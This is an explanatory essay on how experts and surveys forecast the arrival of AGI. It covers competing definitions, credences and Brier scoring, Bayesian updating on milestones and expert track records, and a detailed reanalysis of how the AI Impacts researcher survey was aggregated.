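# How experts and the public form and weigh beliefs about when AGI will arrive

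## What a forecast of AGI states and how belief in it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. The idea had a written definition by 1997. METR, which evaluates AI systems, traces that definition, which covered AI usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, to discussions of international security. Several companies now say they intend to build AGI. Researchers, forecasters and company heads publish dates for its arrival, and most other people who have a date in mind got it from one of them.

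Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the company that became Google DeepMind, give dates for AGI that are hard to compare because they define it differently. In October 2026, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years off, so roughly 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and would test it by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. In an earlier interview, Legg gave even odds by 2028 to a less capable system, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He said "full AGI", which can also produce new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

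Legg and Hassabis could both sign a statement reading "AGI by 2030". But a machine that did ordinary office work and never had an original scientific idea would fulfill Legg's forecast but not Hassabis's. Going by Legg's dates, what Hassabis expects by 2029 would arrive somewhere around 2031 to 2034.

### Credences, timelines and conditions

A credence is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a fair coin landing heads. A belief about when AGI will arrive needs a credence for each year, because AGI by 2050 is at least as probable as AGI by 2030. Together, these credences form a probability distribution, which AI forecasters call a timeline. Its median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

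Hardly anyone has such a curve in mind, so survey researchers build it from a few points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For each milestone, they asked respondents for three pairs, each a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves.

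A median alone doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at an AI company by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland's dates have since moved much earlier, but the shape is typical, with five years between the first two dates and more than fifty between the last two. With a tail that long, the most likely year can come well before the median. This difference caused problems for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

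Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a reader gives this a 60% chance if there is no such slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The reader's unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is slightly below even odds. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents, in their main question, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and people who quote the resulting dates often leave that out.

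### What the date is a date of

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or something close to it. The most familiar is probably the one in the charter of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The table gives that definition and five other targets that forecasters use.

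| Target | What has to be true | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues |
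| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Holden Karnofsky, as cited by Sarma and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work | AI Futures Project |

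The targets differ in the range of work the machine must be able to do. An AI that could run a research laboratory but not wire a house would count as a superhuman AI researcher but fall short of HLMI. The targets also differ in whom the machine has to beat. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire people at random. A Google DeepMind framework he describes compares AI with skilled humans instead, and sets separate thresholds at the 50th percentile, at the 90th, and above everyone. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

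The same label can also have different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, also uses the initials HLMI, but there the H stands for "human" and the target is less demanding. It requires machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The definition of the superhuman AI researcher has changed as well. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) required it to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as the company had human researchers. The definition in the table includes neither number.

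Even specialists confuse feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their own respondents misread the question the same way, which may partly explain why forecasts for FAOL are decades later than those for HLMI.

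### Capability, deployment and transformation

The slip over FAOL matters because a capability can exist for years before it changes much. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products and routines. Societal transformation begins when productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states changes measurably.

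In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Suppose a company has AGI in 2029 and starts selling it in 2031, but its customers take so long to reorganise around it that employment figures don't change until 2046. Both forecasts would be correct, though the two forecasters would have seemed to disagree for most of that time.

Whether the gap will be that long is disputed. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues allow that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. The targets could also arrive in a different order. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage, but Todd notes that an AI that is superb at science could be transformative while still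 unable to do most other jobs. Transformative AI would then arrive before HLMI.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AGI timelines. One is the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which could come before anyone outside a laboratory notices anything.

### Scoring a credence

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is easy to get. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

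The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is sensitive to both calibration and informativeness. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect score is zero, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If only the first two of four events happen, a cautious forecaster who said 70%, 70%, 30% and 30% is off by 0.3 each time and scores 0.09. A bold forecaster who said 95%, 95%, 5% and 95% has three squared errors of 0.0025 and one of 0.9025, which average 0.2275. The bold forecaster was nearly certain every time and right three times out of four, but scored only slightly better than someone who always says 50%.

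Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

### Moving a credence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a credence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4:

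odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by that date.

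Suppose someone had put 20% on a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the speed-up had a 12% chance of appearing if that hypothesis is true and a 2% chance if it is false. (These figures are invented, but they imply a prior chance of 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.04 for the speed-up, close to the model's estimate.) The likelihood ratio is 6, so seeing the speed-up should move the odds from 1:4 to 6:4 and raise the credence to 60%. Had the speed-up been 4% likely either way, it would have been just as surprising, but the ratio would have been 1 and the credence would have stayed at 20%.

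That calculation treats the speed-up as a fact, which makes it first-order evidence, meaning evidence about AI itself. Most people have only testimony, which is evidence about what somebody else believes or reports. An outsider knows that METR reported a speed-up, but METR could be mistaken, and its own range for the overall pace ran from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the outsider raises the 2% to 6% to allow for a mistaken report, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the credence reaches only 33%. Testimony also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, as when someone updates on a test result and then again on an expert who changed their mind because of that result.

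Forecasters also distinguish between the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, such as how fast computing power is growing and which skills AI still lacks. Taking the outside view means finding a class of similar cases and looking at how they turned out.

Lifland's December 2025 forecast combined a detailed model with an outside view. The model put the median for full coding automation at late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for factors missing from models and because a similar correction to the group's previous model had seemed wise in hindsight. This outside view is thin because its reference class is one earlier model. The adjustment also now seems to have been in the wrong direction, since within a year Lifland and colleagues expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, during 2027.

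The usual difficulty is choosing the reference class. The AI Futures Project concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but argues that AI could be the exception because it can in principle do everything. Readers will see this as insight or special pleading depending on the inside view they already hold.

### Why AGI forecasts are hard to score

Weather forecasters get a result every day, but AGI, on any one definition, arrives at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't arrive. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.01. Despite that large gap, Bayes' rule shows that the outcome favours the second forecaster's view by only 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, which is far too little to tell skill from luck.

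Many of the forecast dates are also far off. The 2023 survey's median for HLMI was 2047, so people who must make decisions before then can't wait to find out whether the forecasts were accurate. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of nearer milestones do get resolved, but accuracy on those may not mean accuracy about an event with no precedent.

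The score of an AGI forecast also depends on who judges whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn from. A forecaster who had given 80% to AGI by the end of 2026 would get a Brier score of 0.04 if Agüera y Arcas were the judge and 0.64 if Bach were.

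Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research depended on it. They reaffirmed that process in February 2026, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026). Legg has proposed a public test instead. An AI system would first have to pass on every typical human cognitive task. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system would pass only if they found none. This test might settle the date of Legg's minimal AGI, but Hassabis would still want to see a system come up with something like general relativity.

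## How progress in machine learning affects which claims about AGI are taken seriously

In the 1990s, after two collapses in AI funding, few computer scientists would have said publicly that human-level AI was two or three years away. Hassabis said so in October 2026 and kept his standing as one of the field's leading scientists. Advances in machine learning made this possible in two ways. First, they are evidence about AI itself, since a machine that can prove hard theorems makes it more likely that one able to do most mental work is near. Second, they have given credibility to people the field used to dismiss. A good record is a fair reason to listen to someone, but people tend to extend that trust to everything the person predicts, including things the advances have little bearing on.

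### From progress to credibility

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, posted a 165-page essay on the coming decade of AI in 2024. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put "Trust the trendlines" first among ten takeaways. Aschenbrenner thought that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. Others had called them crazy, he wrote, but they had trusted the trendlines and so had correctly predicted the advances of the past few years. Many people now reason in much the same way:

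1. Some people predicted the recent progress in AI.
2. The progress came.
3. The same people predict that AGI will come soon.
4. So "AGI soon" deserves more credence than it used to get.

It is hard to establish who predicted the progress in machine learning, because most people with a reputation for foresight were vague. Between 2008 and 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who did much to start the worry about advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches about 700 pages of this debate for claims that later events support or undermine, and concludes that Hanson did slightly better.

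Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts that Hanson thought promising. But he also held that algorithms matter far more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Most of deep learning's gains from 2012 to 2020 instead depended on the computing power used in training runs, which doubled every six months. Hanson was also badly wrong in expecting AIs to be able to use Cyc long before they could read ordinary human writing. Both men expected machine intelligence to matter enormously, probably within the century, but neither described how it would develop, so it is generous to credit either with foreseeing ChatGPT.

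The credit a correct prediction earns also depends on what others predicted. If one forecaster gave a result an 80% chance and a rival gave it 60%, the result favours the first by only 4 to 3. When hundreds of people make bold predictions, a few will be right by luck, and those are the ones we hear about afterwards.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, adds that some people are early to an idea because they are overconfident. Someone who began as a sceptic and came round has shown some ability to change their mind, which a pioneer may never have had to do. Another AI researcher replied that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that deferring to pioneers mainly helps people choose which ideas to take seriously, and helps much less with assigning probabilities to them. Garfinkel largely accepted this distinction but thought that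 plenty of people already took the risk of AI killing everyone seriously, and now needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. I think the pioneers have likewise earned a hearing on when AGI will arrive, but this does little to settle the date.

Predicting AGI from recent progress is a much stronger claim than predicting that models will keep improving. Lawfare criticized Aschenbrenner's essay for plotting human and machine intelligence on one axis, arguing that this hides how differently their strengths are distributed. Its examples, such as models inventing cases for a legal brief, are from 2024 and have dated more than its logical point. A trend in one ability supports a forecast about other abilities only if they tend to improve together.

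There is some evidence that progress on one machine learning task spreads to others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and that it turned out to be good at generating text and images as well. Reasoning models have a similar history, having started with school mathematics and simple coding problems. This is a decent argument that progress spreads, but it doesn't show how far or how fast.

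### What a milestone is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, or odds of 1 to 19. An AI system then passes a milestone that the reader considers three times as likely in a world where AGI is that close as in one where it isn't. The odds rise to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

If a reader's credence in AGI within five years rises from 5% to 14%, it has nearly tripled, which may well justify changing a career plan or a government budget. But the reader should still think that the people who predict AGI within five years are probably wrong.

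Suppose a second and a third milestone follow, and the reader would also have called each of them three times as likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by three each time brings the credence to 59%. This is nearly always a mistake, because milestones in AI share causes. The larger model or better training method behind the first result often leads to the next two within months. After the first milestone is reached, the reader might think the second 90% likely if AGI is near and 75% likely even if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.2.

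| Milestones passed | Credence if each counts in full | Credence if later ones have a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 14% | 14% |
| Two | 32% | 16% |
| Three | 59% | 19% |

The right likelihood ratio for each new milestone takes into account everything the reader has already seen. A later milestone can still deserve a large ratio if it needed something the earlier ones didn't.

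The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster's credibility. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain forecaster understands where AI is going. The reader puts the probability of AGI within five years at 40% if she does and 1% if she doesn't, which gives an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 5%. Then a milestone she predicted arrives, and it was three times as likely if she understands AI as if she doesn't. The probability that she understands it rises to 25%, and if the milestone bears on AGI only in this way, the reader's probability of AGI within five years rises to about 11%. Also tripling the odds of AGI because of the milestone itself would count the same evidence twice.

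### Credibility lost and regained

Herbert Simon's record shows that success in AI research does not guarantee accurate forecasts. He and Allen Newell had one of the field's first successes with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and in 1985 no machine was close to doing all human work.

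Simon had inside knowledge and a working program, but his forecast was still off by decades because he assumed that the methods that worked on logic would also work on other kinds of thinking.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the impact its researchers had promised, and Britain cut most of its funding for AI research. American military funders also pulled back in the 1970s. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by specialists. These periods, known as AI winters, led a generation of researchers to avoid grand claims, and some avoided the term "artificial intelligence" altogether.

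The AI winters were good evidence that researchers had overpromised and that the methods of the day wouldn't scale. They were much weaker evidence about what neural networks could do with a million times more computing power, which nobody had been able to try. Here too, how respectable a claim was didn't match the evidence for it, and this time the mismatch hurt people who turned out to be right.

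Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who kept working on neural networks when the approach was out of fashion. In 2012 Hinton and two students built AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the deep learning boom. The language model GPT-3 followed in 2020. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that it could follow instructions to some extent and do basic reasoning after seeing a few examples. In November 2022, ChatGPT let the public try such a model. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, later aced a bar exam.

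In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". One of his reasons was that copies of a digital network can share what each one learns, which brains can't do. Bengio also changed his mind that year, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence.

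These two announcements led people to take short timelines much more seriously. Both men had been right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong, and both were now contradicting their own earlier views, which people are usually reluctant to do. But their record on neural networks doesn't guarantee that they can predict dates well. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Five years later, radiologists were still reading scans. His announcement also gave less new information to people who had already updated their views after using GPT-4, because they had seen much of what changed his mind.

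### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no amount of progress before AGI exists will change everybody's mind the way it changed Hinton's.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in the groups were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves that problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has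 heard it. He compares advances in AI to the smoke, because someone can always argue that they mean nothing.

He gives several reasons for expecting this to last. Even the people who build a technology can fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before their first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that such a flight was fifty years away. People outside the leading project know less than those working on it. The signs that sceptical researchers say they are waiting for would also come too late. Some will believe in AGI when they can see how to build it, or when their own work stops feeling difficult, but frontier research always feels difficult because researchers are paid to work on the hard parts.

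Yudkowsky also doubted that confident sceptics had a model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One said a robot couldn't empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, and was confident that scores, then at 50 to 60%, wouldn't reach 80 to 90%. Within months a new paper reported a score of about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but made it look much less safe.

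Grace (2021), who also led the surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of the essay but not with its account of alarms. She says even fire alarms don't work the way it describes. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a real alarm was ringing. In her view, people usually escape danger as evidence and discussion slowly build up, helped by a few who speak up early despite the embarrassment. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, proposed watching for "canaries", lesser achievements whose arrival would warn that human-level AI was on its way. One objection in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion of his proposal, is that a canary helps only if it comes well before AGI.

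So far both Yudkowsky and Grace have been partly right. In April 2022 a member of the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk, published *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, but soon retracted it. The author stood by the probabilities but apologised for the call to act on them, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. A year later, concern about AI was mainstream, and some people concluded that ChatGPT had been the fire alarm.

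Progress in machine learning has not brought experts to agreement about AGI. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still held that AGI is achievable but that large language models won't get us there (Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*). In late November 2026, when AI was solving famous mathematical problems, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. But according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, both thought that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

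That last point counts against the more pessimistic part of Yudkowsky's essay. He expected that, shortly before AGI arrived, people might just about dare to say it was ten years away. People now say two or three years without much embarrassment. Either AGI is very near or he underestimated how willing people would be to predict that it is.

### Two changes of mind

Most people who change their minds about AGI don't publish their estimates from before and after, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did so in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. At the start of that year, he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

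Fast progress can lower a forecaster's credence if they had expected it to be even faster, as happened with Greenblatt. AI had been improving faster than usual. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. This length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought that models might manage eight-hour tasks by August, and they didn't.

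Greenblatt's numbers also imply how strong he took the evidence to be. Going from 25% to 15% moves the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, so he treated the year's events as roughly half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. For 2033 the ratio is about 0.82. The difference makes sense because a year without a big jump counts more against a date that requires several big jumps than against one that steady progress could reach. Steady growth in the 2025 data also made him more willing to extrapolate, which was a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but other considerations outweighed it.

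In the comments on the Redwood Research post, a reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model. Greenblatt replied that the update came mostly from 2025 as a whole and that GPT-5 had only prompted the write-up.

Patel shortened his timeline in November 2026. He had once suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, in an interview on the Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

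Models' progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high school competition problems, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving open problems, and then a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel also relied on other evidence, including METR's assessment of the pace of work at Anthropic.

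These milestones are correlated, so someone who had multiplied their odds at every step would have become far too confident. But Patel's argument doesn't depend on doing that. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, in that both involve long lists of well-defined problems where persistence and wide knowledge help and ideas are easy to test. If so, AI that can do this mathematics will soon do AI research, which will improve AI at everything else.

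The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI is learning to prove theorems but has hardly shown that it can pose deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need that, because they want training recipes that work and don't much care about theory for its own sake. Cindy Wu pointed out that somebody has to define the measure of success, and that a model can raise its score without getting better at what the score was meant to capture, which seems to me a harder problem. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The mathematical results don't settle this, since a person can accept all the proofs and still think that AI research is messier than Patel supposes.

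Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November updates but thought many of them were late. He complained that people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal pace for months. One possible reason is that METR is independent, so its word deserves more weight than a company's. Another is that its report made short timelines more respectable and therefore easier to admit to. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

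### Moving the goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often complain that sceptics change the test whenever AI passes it. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander traced the history of such tests in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Alan Turing proposed conversation in 1950, some scientists suggested chess in the 1970s, and others chose Winograd schemas in the 2010s. Computers more or less passed each test, but hardly anyone concluded that they were truly intelligent.

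Alexander offers three explanations for why people don't count AI's successes as intelligence. Intelligence may be easier to fake than we thought, we may be too vain to grant it to machines, or it may always look like mere search and statistics once we can see how it works. He accepts all three to some degree. A single success usually looks to him like a trick, but the whole series looks more like people raising the standard each time a machine meets it.

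Yudkowsky gives a good reason why single AI successes can look unimpressive afterwards. We don't know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used techniques that were hard to apply to anything but chess, so people mostly learned that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it as better evidence of progress towards AGI. By this standard, a sceptic may fairly drop a test after AI passes it if they can point to something about how it passed, but not if they would have dropped it whatever the method, because then a pass could never have changed their view.

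Proofs are the latest case. Simon's list in 1957 included an important new theorem. In 2024 Alexander could still say that AI invented new proofs only in one narrow area, and not of anything people cared about. That objection no longer holds. In June 2026 Patel opened an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson by asking whether discovering new proofs was AGI. By November Patel was calling GPT-6 a narrow intelligence too, because it could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't do his video editor's job.

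## What surveys of AI researchers ask and what they find

Most AI researchers never publish their changes of mind as Greenblatt and Patel did, so finding out what the field expects requires surveys. AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job (FAOL) only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

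### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues wanted to survey everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and they found addresses for about 20,000 people. Grace described the procedure in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to the survey's critics. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents got $50, and people who didn't answer got several reminders. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part.

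To cover more ground in one short survey, the researchers put most questions to a random subset of respondents. The HLMI question got 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. They also split the respondents at random into two halves. One half received probabilities and had to supply dates: in how many years would there be a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance and a 90% chance? The other half received dates and had to supply probabilities: how likely was HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For FAOL the last date was 50 years away.)

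The raw answers are more informative than the published curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, lists the median answer to each question.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
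| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, but those who were asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of 30%. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the probability at 20 years was 2%. The estimate for the early 2040s could therefore be 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the wording of the question.

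### From three answers to one date

The gamma distribution, which Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers, is a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. If a respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the researchers looked for the curve F that made this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

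A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match a respondent's three answers exactly. The mismatch is small for someone who gave the median HLMI dates of 5, 20 and 50 years, since a curve through the first two points gives about 88% at 50 years instead of 90%. But Adamczewski found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by more than 700. Such large errors can occur because the fitting method uses squared differences in probability. It counts a miss of 0.05 as equally bad everywhere, although moving from 0.94 to 0.99 is a much bigger change of belief than moving from 0.50 to 0.55.

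Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why.

The way the curves are combined matters far more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year:

G(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fⱼ(t)

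The much-quoted 2047 is the year in which G reaches 50%. Because G is a mean, that year can be far from the date a typical researcher would give, though people often read it that way. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 90% for an early year. Their mean is about 25% and their median is 5%. For a much later year, they might give 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of about 75% and a median of 95%. A few enthusiasts raise the mean in the early years, and a few sceptics lower it in the later ones. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four of the single occupations in the survey.

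Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give useless results, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for FAOL it was about 784,000 years.

Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more weight than the ordinary mean does. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the geometric method gives 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the results fall to 1.0% and 5.05%. But the geometric method fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many of these respondents did. Adamczewski estimates that using the ordinary mean is roughly equivalent to raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%. That seems drastic, because half of the respondents had to give dates for those two probabilities.

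His own version takes the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Answers used | How combined | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His date for even odds of FAOL is 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. The same survey answers can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean and moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He is very confident only that any summary should show how widely respondents disagreed. On his curves, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

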